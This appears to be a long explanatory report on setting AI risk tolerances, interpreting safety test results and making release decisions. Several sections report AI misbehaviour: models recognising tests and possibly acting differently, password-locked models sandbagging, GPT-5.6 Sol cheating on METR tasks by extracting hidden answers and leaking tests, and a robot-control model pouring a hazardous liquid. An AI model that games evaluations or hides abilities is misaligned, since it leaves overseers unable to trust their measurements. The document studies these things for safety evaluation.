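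The acceptable increase in risk has to be stated in absolute terms. As Koessler and colleagues observe, 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. Some risks, such as loss of control over an AI system, have no baseline because they cannot occur in a world without such systems.

Estimates of marginal risk depend on the baseline. Developers could compare a model with human performance, with the technology of a fixed year, with their own previous model or with a competitor's. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into "pre-AI", such as the technology of 2023, and "post-AI", which include the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which type they use.

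The difference grows over successive releases. Suppose the tolerance is 5 expected deaths a year and each of ten models adds 4. If the baseline includes the earlier models, all ten pass, and together they add 40 expected deaths a year. If the baseline is fixed, the second model fails because it brings the total to 8. GAMAB also uses a moving baseline, but it permits no increase in risk over the state of the art, so each newly approved system should be at least as safe as the last.

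Fixed baselines have a drawback too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report series from an industry body, warns that they could handicap a developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. It also acknowledges the danger of moving baselines and leaves the question open. The tenth developer in the example has a fair complaint, because a fixed baseline blocks its model largely because of deaths that other models cause, and blocking it would prevent only 4 of the 40.

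Alaga and Chen want developers to state which baseline they use and to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Reporting risk against both baselines would help, because the post-AI figure measures what one release changes, while the pre-AI figure measures how far AI has raised the risk overall. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is firmer about open-weight models, holding that their release must not depend on a comparison with the previous open-weight release.

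#### Competitors as the baseline

By October 2025, the safety policies of at least six AI companies referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Under such a policy, a company might weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones, on the reasoning that attackers will use the less protected model anyway. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

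Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for the argument to work in cases of deliberate misuse. Attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They find the first two conditions questionable, and the third unlikely because models can have complementary strengths. The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a poorly protected chatbot gives some of its users dangerous health advice, a second one will reach and harm more users.

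A company would also have to know how capable the competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work, which may be hard to establish even for the company's own model. A company under competitive pressure would probably err toward judging its competitor careless, because it benefits from that conclusion.

Even perfect information would not solve the problem. Williams and colleagues compare it to the case of a worker exposed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that protecting the worker at their own mine would have made no difference, yet the worker dies because all five owners failed to provide protection. Some courts would hold every owner liable.

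A similar effect appears when several developers could each cause a catastrophe. A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* reasons that, with only three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. This is roughly true when each developer's risk is small. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total is 2.97%, and the third adds 0.98 percentage points. If each has an 80% chance, the total is 99.2%, but the third adds only 3.2 points to the 96% from the other two. A reckless developer's marginal risk therefore looks smaller when the other developers are more reckless. This is a serious defect in a release criterion, and it seems hard to fix without some limit on total risk.

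### Harms that resist numbers

Even when a number exists, it can be the wrong basis for a decision. In a hypothetical example, a company replaces its recruiters with an AI system for screening job applications. Out of 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women, the recruiters wrongly rejected 150 of each. The AI system wrongly rejects 80 men and 180 women. Total errors fall from 300 to 260, so the system passes a test of overall equivalence and reduces the expected harm. But it treats women worse than men, and worse than the recruiters did.

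Every figure in this example can be measured, but adding them up is a problem because a man's better chances do not compensate the woman who loses hers. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds are based mainly on the principle of utility and may need adjusting for fairness and rights. US oil and gas facilities, for instance, have to meet stricter limits where vulnerable people are present, such as in schools and hospitals. The company could likewise set a maximum gap between the two error rates alongside its limit on the total. A risk model can't be used to determine how large a gap is acceptable, if any, because that is a legal and moral question.

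Other harms cannot be expressed even as a rate. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) lists equity, loss of privacy and public trust among the impacts that teams cannot quantify. For fairness, it describes five levels of risk appetite in words, from "averse" to "eager". A "cautious" department accepts only projects with little chance of a significant unfair impact, and only if the benefits outweigh the risk. Two teams could interpret "little chance" differently, so worded levels are easier to reinterpret after the results are in. They still commit somebody beforehand, because the toolkit requires the organisation's board to approve them before anyone plans mitigations.

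Capability thresholds don't help much with harms like discrimination, because a model can discriminate without being especially capable. Ziosi and colleagues report that some researchers propose thresholds for discrimination and socioeconomic harm, while others see serious difficulties in translating such harms into the terms of risk management at all. A sensible minimum would be to let failure on a rights criterion block a release, however good the other results are.

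### Who should set the level

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate body to define risk thresholds, with companies second best, because much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people outside the company. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, want academia and civil society involved as well. They point to food and medicines, where manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their products' safety. They also doubt that industry bodies are independent, since the leading developers provide nearly all their funding.

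The risk levels that companies set for themselves have so far been hard for outsiders to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' policies against criteria from risk management, and every developer got less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that external parties can verify. If only the company can interpret its risk tolerance, there is little to stop it from changing that tolerance in hindsight.

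AI companies hold much of the knowledge that regulators need. Developers know more than governments about what their models can do and how people use them, although governments know more about malicious actors and society's weak points. Another danger is that experts will settle a moral question among themselves because it looks technical. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* criticises AI risk management for favouring practices that fit the expertise of large technology companies and may not reduce harm enough.

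Dividing the work between a public authority and developers could ease both problems. The authority would choose the tolerance after open consultation, as US nuclear regulators did for their safety goals. Developers would derive capability thresholds from it and publish the inputs, and the authority would check the derivation, if necessary with its own estimates. The authority could also limit the combined risk from all developers, which no single company can do. If society tolerates 5 added deaths a year from all models together and ten developers are active, an equal division leaves each with 0.5. In the worked example, this would cut the permitted rise in an attacker's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.01 percentage points.

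## What a test result establishes

Suppose the shop repairs its refund agent and repeats the scripted conversations, and the agent pays none of the 1,000 ineligible requests. The shop wants to know how much money it will lose, but this result doesn't establish that. A sample of 1,000 conversations can miss a rare failure. Cleverer scripts might have fooled the agent, and real customers may try things the scripts left out. The loss also depends on how many people try to get refunds they aren't eligible for and how soon somebody notices the wrong payments.

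Testers of frontier models must make the same inferences with less information. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's laboratory, Kaur (2026) sets three conditions for inferring from a test that a model is safe in use. The test must include enough trials, its inputs must represent real use, and the model's good behaviour must extend beyond the test's prompts.

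### Presence and absence

If a model completes a simulated break-in once, unaided and without exploiting a bug in the test, it has the ability to do so. Testers have to rule out luck, leaked answers and scoring errors, but after that, later failures don't change the conclusion. Kaur expresses this using odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If a testing procedure produces a false alarm once in 100 times, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 100.

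It is much harder to show that a model lacks a capability than to show that it has one. The claim that a model cannot help anyone break into a network covers every way of asking, every tool a user might connect and every further round of training. Failed attempts rule out only what the testers tried, and a strong model that was tested badly can get the same score as a weak one. Medical reviewers face this problem with drugs that have no reported side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long.

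A run without failures is better evidence about how often a model fails than about whether it can fail. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or to 0.5%. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds of the higher rate fall about 14-fold. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the odds by only 23%, while one harmful answer in 520 prompts raises them by 54%. Kaur concludes that for common failures a run without failures is stronger evidence than one observed failure. This is correct but less surprising than it sounds, because testers would expect about five failures in 520 prompts at a 1% rate, so seeing only one also favours the lower rate.

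### The 3/n bound

A clean run supports an upper bound on the failure rate. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who reported operations without complications. For smaller samples the exact equation is better. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI, recorded no false alarms on 20 components and reported an upper limit of 13.9%, where 3/n would give 15%. The result passed because the limit was below a tolerance of 20% fixed in advance.

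After 1,000 clean trials, the shop can say that the agent's failure rate on such requests is probably below 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The last column of the table, which follows Kaur's calculation, gives the chance that a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 passes the test without a failure.

| Clean trials | Upper bound | Failures allowed per million uses | Chance that a model failing 1 in 1,000 times passes |
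|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 | 78% |
| 520 | 0.58% | 5,800 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 37% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 | 12% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 | 0.7% |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million uses, testers would need 3 million trials without a failure. Proving a driverless car safe by driving it is slow for the same reason.

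*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety practice, points out that the bound applies separately to each subgroup. If only 50 of the shop's 1,000 conversations were in Welsh, the bound for Welsh-speaking customers is 6%. The bound also depends on what counts as a failure, so "no failures" can mean very different things without a definition. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of failures in use under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, while the broadest also counts any failure to refuse and gibberish.

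### Dependent trials, attackers and changed conditions

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If the agent resists one version of a false claim about a manager's approval, it will probably resist the other 24. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the shop's 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends models that represent the dependence directly.

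Published results often lack the information for such a correction. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave four harmful results out of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur notes that readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which matters more to users, from these figures. Among nine public reports from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

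Attackers cause a different problem because they don't choose their prompts at random. Suppose one wording in 100,000 reliably tricks the agent. A random test of 1,000 wordings will miss it 99% of the time, but a customer who finds it can use it every day. Even if a prompt works only 1% of the time, somebody who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate this kind of risk from a small test. They measure the probability that each prompt produces the harmful behaviour, even if it is tiny, whereas an ordinary test records only a pass or a failure. They then fit a line to the ten most dangerous prompts (on a suitably transformed scale) and extend it to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. In tests on Claude models that used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict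 the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and was too low 34% of the time. The method uses more information from a test than counting failures does, but it assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt.

If real use differs from the test, the bound may not apply. A model could handle every kind of request in a test flawlessly and still fail on every kind the test left out. To apply the bound to real use, the tester needs a reason to think that real use resembles the test. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it looks, because they were meant to imitate attackers, and Kaur knew of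 no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it can fall short when testers give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have. Small differences in prompt wording can also change the result.

In *EvalDetectBench*, for example, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. They found that questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance with another. Choosing questions separately for each model produced better results for three of the four models they checked. A tester who had tuned the questions on one model and reused them on the others would have underestimated how well those three could tell tests from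 real use.

More testing effort doesn't always improve a model's results. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) barely raised one model's success on a cybersecurity benchmark. The choice of benchmark affected success more than any other factor. A plateau like this is some evidence that the testers have reached the model's limit, but it only reflects the effect of more tokens, and a better tool might still have helped.

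A positive control is a more direct check on elicitation. Testers apply their procedure to a model they know has the ability and record how often they find it. In Kaur's illustrative case, a red-teaming campaign finds the problem in 90% of unsafe models and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. A campaign that finds nothing then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark testing for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to have the same effect. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because an expert chooses each prompt in light of the previous answers. If the campaign instead raised a false alarm for 85% of safe models, finding nothing would reduce the odds by only a third. Developers rarely report these detection rates, which makes their clean results hard to weigh.

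Researchers can create positive controls by teaching a model to hide something. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes models that imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability. If the imitation were perfect, testers without the password could not reveal the ability through prompts and would have to alter the model itself. An outside assessor who can only prompt a model therefore has weaker grounds for concluding that it lacks an ability than one who can also train it.

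### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave better or deliberately underperform during the test. Li and colleagues measured this ability in 12 models using 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score of 0.89 means the model, given one conversation of each kind, would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-model developers (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) scored highest in its family.

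These scores measure what models can do when asked, not whether a model will consider, without being prompted, whether it is being tested and act on the answer. Models do sometimes raise the question themselves. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of explicit remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. They treat such remarks as a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, because it may recognise one without mentioning it.

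Evidence is mixed on whether models behave more safely when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If the suspicion caused the difference and arose in half of all episodes, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour would be about 31.5% when the real rate was 39%. However, the difference may arise because scenarios that look more like tests are also easier to handle safely. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one episode the model reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse, then poured the hazardous liquid anyway. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal signals for being tested and its safety-related behaviour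 changed too. The effect is therefore real in some models, but nobody can yet confidently correct a test score for it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the flawed test

Errors in a test can also make an ability look greater than it is. In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model runs. The suite contained over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, and the longest would take a person about a day.

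The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

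| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

When a model steals the solution to a task, evaluators can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success, or discard it, but none of these options is clearly right. The model hasn't shown whether it can do the work, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success probably overestimates its ability, since finding a bug can be much easier than completing a day-long task. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR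 did not consider any of the three figures produced by these methods a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using the other benchmarks is reasonable because they are unlikely to have the same bugs. But the trend is the weakest evidence for a model that departs from it, and such models are the most important ones for a safety test to detect. OpenAI also supplied much of the information and had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public material. OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, according to METR, which cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

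The cheating was evidence about the model's tendencies, and METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such overt misbehaviour. METR might be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A clean result is therefore ambiguous about a model's behaviour as well as its ability, and METR doubts that pre-release tests can resolve this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

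### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A sound test of a model can still predict harm poorly, because harm depends on what people can do with the model's help. For example, models score well on written biology questions, but growing cells also takes practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how people performed in the laboratory with that help. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off.

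The main measure was completion of three tasks that together represent the core of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Assessors did not know which group had submitted the samples. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62 (P = 0.759).

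This result does not rule out that the models helped. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, and the corresponding interval for people with AI runs from about 1.6% to 17%. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups, and chose a sample large enough to detect that difference. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

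The partial results slightly favour the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues afterwards added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They take the upper end as evidence that average effects above 2.6-fold are unlikely for these models and users.

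The worked example in the previous section tolerated a rise in attackers' know-how from 20% to 22%, a ratio of 1.1. The trial was far too small to distinguish that rise from no effect or from a doubling, so it can't settle a release decision that depends on that limit. It did provide useful evidence that benchmark scores don't directly measure danger. Expert-written questions may overstate how much a model helps a beginner, who can't tell which answers are wrong. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences.

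The trial may also understate what a determined person could achieve, because participants had four hours of training in using AI and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. It may overstate it in other ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials or combine the tasks into a complete project. Hong and colleagues advise against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and it is weak evidence about the more capable models released in 2026.

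### Early-warning thresholds and safety margins

With errors this large, a developer that waits until a measured score reaches the capability threshold may act too late. An early-warning threshold is a lower score at which the developer begins more thorough testing and prepares the safeguards that the capability threshold would require. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety margin. Once a model crosses the early-warning threshold, the less thorough tests can no longer rule out that it is dangerous, but they don't establish that it is.

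The margin below the threshold should be based on the errors in the particular test, including the statistical uncertainty of the score and any ability the testers failed to elicit, rather than on an arbitrary round figure such as 20%. It also has to allow for progress before the next test, as customers find better tools or the developer trains the model further. METR considered such progress when it found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain severe risks. It later judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was still a low-risk increment, partly because the model's architecture and training incentives had not changed in ways that mattered for those risks. METR estimated this model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

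That range can serve in a hypothetical calculation. Suppose a developer sets its capability threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours.

1. The upper end of METR's range is about 2.2 times the central estimate, so the true horizon could be 2.2 times the measured one.
2. In earlier tests with positive controls, better elicitation increased the horizon by up to half, which is a factor of 1.5.
3. The next full test is four months away, and horizons double in that time, which is a factor of 2.

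The product is about 6.5, so the early-warning threshold should be 40 / 6.5, or roughly 6 hours. This is cautious because it assumes that the first two errors are both at their worst. If they are independent, a developer could justify a somewhat smaller margin. If the interval were as wide as GPT-5.6 Sol's was when METR counted cheating as failure, the factor for uncertainty would rise to 3.5 and the threshold would fall to less than 4 hours. Better measurement therefore lets the developer go further before the expensive tests begin.

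Rare failures need a different calculation. Forecasts made with Jones and colleagues' method were more than ten times too high or too low 28% of the time. A developer using the method could require the forecast to be at most a tenth of its tolerance, but would still occasionally be wrong. When a test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate already accounts for sampling error, but it still needs an allowance for prompts that are not independent and for differences between the test and real use.

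Adding a margin doesn't make every test result usable. If the same calculation used METR's interval after discarding the cheating attempts, the early-warning threshold would be about five minutes, which almost any current model would exceed. Deliberate underperformance creates a similar problem, because the tester doesn't know how far the score falls below the model's actual ability and so has no error to put into the calculation. In either case, the developer needs a different kind of evidence before it can use the score.

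## From evidence to a decision

Waiting for better evidence is itself a decision. A developer or regulator with a test result in hand can choose among five outcomes:

- go: the system proceeds as planned;
- conditional go: it proceeds with stated limits, such as fewer users, fewer tools or added monitoring;
- delay for mitigation: the developer changes the system and tests it again;
- no-go: the developer abandons this version, or this use of it;
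- withdrawal: the developer or regulator takes back an earlier permission.

For frontier models, a conditional go can take several forms. Ziosi and colleagues mention gradual release and hosted access, where customers use the model on the developer's computers without receiving a copy. A developer can withdraw a hosted model by switching it off, but it can't retrieve an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it.

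A frontier model can pass through at least four gates:

| Gate | Evidence available | Who is exposed if the decision is wrong | Possible conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Results from earlier or smaller models | Owners of any systems the model can reach during training | Isolated training environments, pauses for tests |
| Internal use | Tests of the trained model | The company, and outsiders its network can reach | Narrow permissions, monitoring |
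| Limited release | The above, plus records of internal use | Selected customers and anyone they can harm | Vetted users, limits on use |
| General release | The above, plus records of the limited release | The public | Filters, monitoring, a plan for withdrawal |

Outsiders know least about the second gate. The most advanced systems often go into internal use first, yet Ziosi and colleagues found far less information about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on external release. Some researchers suspect that developers largely lack internal rules for it. The *RAI Toolkit*, a US defence guide to responsible AI, has a gate before any of these four. Its first stage ends with a decision on whether to proceed at all, before the team has defined any requirements or built anything, so a no-go then wastes the least work.

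### A rule for stopping

Decision theory offers a simple way to choose between going and stopping when the evidence is inconclusive. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the risk is unacceptable. Let *L* be the cost of wrongly proceeding and *D* the cost of wrongly stopping, and count the right decision as costing nothing. Proceeding then has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *D*. Stopping is cheaper when

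*pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which means *p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

If wrongly proceeding and wrongly stopping are equally harmful, the developer should stop when the risk is more likely than not to be unacceptable. If wrongly proceeding is 99 times as harmful as wrongly stopping, the developer should stop when the probability that the risk is unacceptable exceeds 1%.

This is why "we cannot rule it out" can be a good reason to hold back a model. A developer may believe its model is 97% likely to be acceptable and still be right to stop, because a 3% chance of the worse mistake is too high. But no test can rule out a capability altogether, so a developer that stopped whenever it couldn't rule one out would never release anything. The developer also has to say how likely it still is that the model has the capability, and what likelihood would be tolerable.

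The rule also indicates how much testing is enough. In Kaur's illustrative example, a red-teaming campaign that finds nothing divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. Suppose experts put the probability at 20% before testing, which is odds of 1 to 4. One clean campaign reduces that probability to 2.7%, two to 0.3%, and three to 0.03%.

| Cost of wrongly proceeding, as a multiple of wrongly stopping | Stop if the probability exceeds | Clean campaigns needed |
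|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 9 | 10% | 1 |
| 99 | 1% | 2 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 3 |

These numbers assume that the campaigns are independent, so a second campaign by the same team with the same methods should count for less.

Conditions on a release can change the decision because they change the possible savings and losses. Suppose the refund agent would save the shop €5,000 a month in staff time, while a bad release would lose €50,000 before the weekly check of the accounts. The shop should delay for a month if the chance of a bad release exceeds 5,000 / 55,000, or about 9%. If the shop limits automatic refunds to €500 a day and has staff approve the rest, the agent saves only €3,000 a month, but the loss in a week can't exceed €3,500. The threshold for delaying rises to 3,000 / 6,500, or about 46%. At a 20% chance of a bad release, the shop should therefore release the agent only with the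 cap.

Limiting the number of users may help less with a dangerous capability. If one skilled attacker is enough to cause the worst outcome, releasing to 5% of customers removes much less than 95% of the risk, unless the developer has checked who those customers are.

#### What the rule assumes

The rule minimises expected cost, so it treats a sure loss of €1 million and a 1% chance of losing €100 million as equally bad. People who would pay extra to avoid the larger loss should stop at a lower probability. The rule also uses one figure, *L*, for every unacceptable outcome, although releasing a system slightly over its limit is a very different mistake from releasing one that kills thousands.

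It also treats stopping as final, but a delay often produces new evidence. *D* should therefore be the cost of the delay being considered, which may be far below the value of the product. If a year's delay is justified when the probability is above 1%, a month's delay at a twelfth of the cost is justified above about 0.08%, provided a month is long enough to settle the question.

People can dispute all three inputs. For an event that has never happened, *p* is a judgement, and two well-informed people could easily differ by a factor of ten. Estimating *L* means comparing deaths with lost revenue or delayed benefits. If *L* includes human extinction, the permitted probability can become so small that no test could show a system meets it. People disagree about whether this is a reason to stop or to distrust the rule.

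The most practical dispute is probably over whose costs count. Suppose that a wrongful delay costs a company €10 million, and that a wrongful release also costs it €10 million in lost business and legal claims but costs society €990 million in total. If the company counts only its own losses, it should release the system unless the probability that the risk is unacceptable exceeds 50%. Counting society's losses lowers that threshold to 1%. Two people who agree on every test result can therefore reach opposite decisions, which makes the choice of decision-maker important.

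### Who accepts the risk

In the US military, larger risks go to more senior decision-makers. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) is the standard for managing hazards in defence systems. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), amends it.

Assessors first give each hazard a severity category. "Catastrophic" covers a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" includes permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, and losses from $1 million. "Marginal" begins with an injury that costs a day's work or a loss of $100,000, and anything smaller is "negligible". Assessors then choose a probability level, and a matrix combines the two:

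| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. Warnings, training and protective equipment can never move a hazard to that level.

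The standard leaves the choice of signatories to a separate instruction. Under that instruction in 2015, a programme manager could accept low and medium risks, but only a program executive officer, who oversees several programmes, could accept serious risks, and only the military department's acquisition executive could accept high risks. For serious and high risks, a user representative of equivalent rank to the signatory must agree first. In a test, this representative comes from the command responsible for the people exposed to the risk.

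The hospital robot isn't a military system, but it can illustrate the matrix. With nurses checking, it put a reading in the wrong patient's record about once in 500 days, which is about seven times in ten years. If one such error in 1,000 led to a death, the chance of a death over those ten years would be about 0.7%. Programmes document their own numerical definitions, so suppose this one defines "occasional" as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and "remote" as between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. A death is then "occasional", and the risk is high. An independent second identity check cuts the probability to about 0.007%, which is "remote", so the risk falls to serious and someone one level lower can sign. This gives the engineers an immediate reason to reduce the risk, because a safer design needs approval from someone easier to reach.

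Acceptance must come before anyone is exposed to the hazard. It applies to a particular configuration during a particular event, such as a test or the start of operational use, so one system may need several acceptances. The four AI gates could work the same way, so that the signature for internal use would not permit a public release.

The matrix has a serious weakness for frontier AI. Its top severity category, "catastrophic", starts at one death, so it covers both an accident that kills one person and one that kills 10,000. A 1 in 2 million chance of 10,000 deaths would be "improbable", and therefore medium risk, while a 1 in 100,000 chance of one death could be "remote", and therefore serious risk. The first risk has 500 times the expected deaths, but a less senior official can accept it. The Department of Defense permits tailored matrices with formal approval, and a developer of frontier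 models would need at least one severity category above "catastrophic".

It would also need a substitute for some of the probabilities. The standard says that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data. It instead uses the software's degree of control, which ranges from acting on its own with no chance for anyone to intervene to issuing commands that need a separate step before they take effect. The more control the software has and the more severe the consequences, the more rigorous its development and testing must be, and skipping the required work raises the assessed risk. This seems sensible for AI agents, since their permissions are much easier to establish than their failure rates.

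#### The official who authorises a federal system

US federal agencies use a different arrangement for their information systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *authorizing official* defines the role as an official who formally assumes responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk to individuals and to the agency's mission, assets and reputation. The NIST control reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6* requires this person to be a senior official and to authorise the system before it begins operating.

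The official bases the decision on a package of documents, which NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* lists as an executive summary, the security and privacy plan, the assessment reports, and a plan of action with milestones. The plan of action makes a conditional go possible because it can commit the system's owner to fixing known weaknesses by set dates. A NIST FAQ (2016) also covers interim authorisations, denials and rescissions, so the federal process has a counterpart for most of the five outcomes.

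MIL-STD-882E and NIST's process differ mainly in what each decision covers. Under MIL-STD-882E, the level of each hazard determines who signs for it. Under NIST's process, one official answers for the whole system, so someone has to look at all its risks together. This official cannot also be the system's owner, according to *800-137*, a summary of the framework. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* lets owners recommend accepting more risk when the controls they share with other systems are inadequate, but the official decides.

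#### What a name adds

The risk owner in a register manages a risk from day to day, while these officials accept it on behalf of an organisation. In the shop, the head of payments could be the risk owner, but the managing director should be the one to accept the risk, because the head of payments may be the one who wants the agent.

An official who has to sign a decision alone has a strong reason to ask about gaps in the evidence, whereas each member of a committee can assume that another member has looked into them. After an accident, investigators can also establish what the signatory knew and which conditions the signatory set. Making the official personally answerable for harm to outsiders can also partly correct the imbalance between the harm the organization bears and the harm the public bears.

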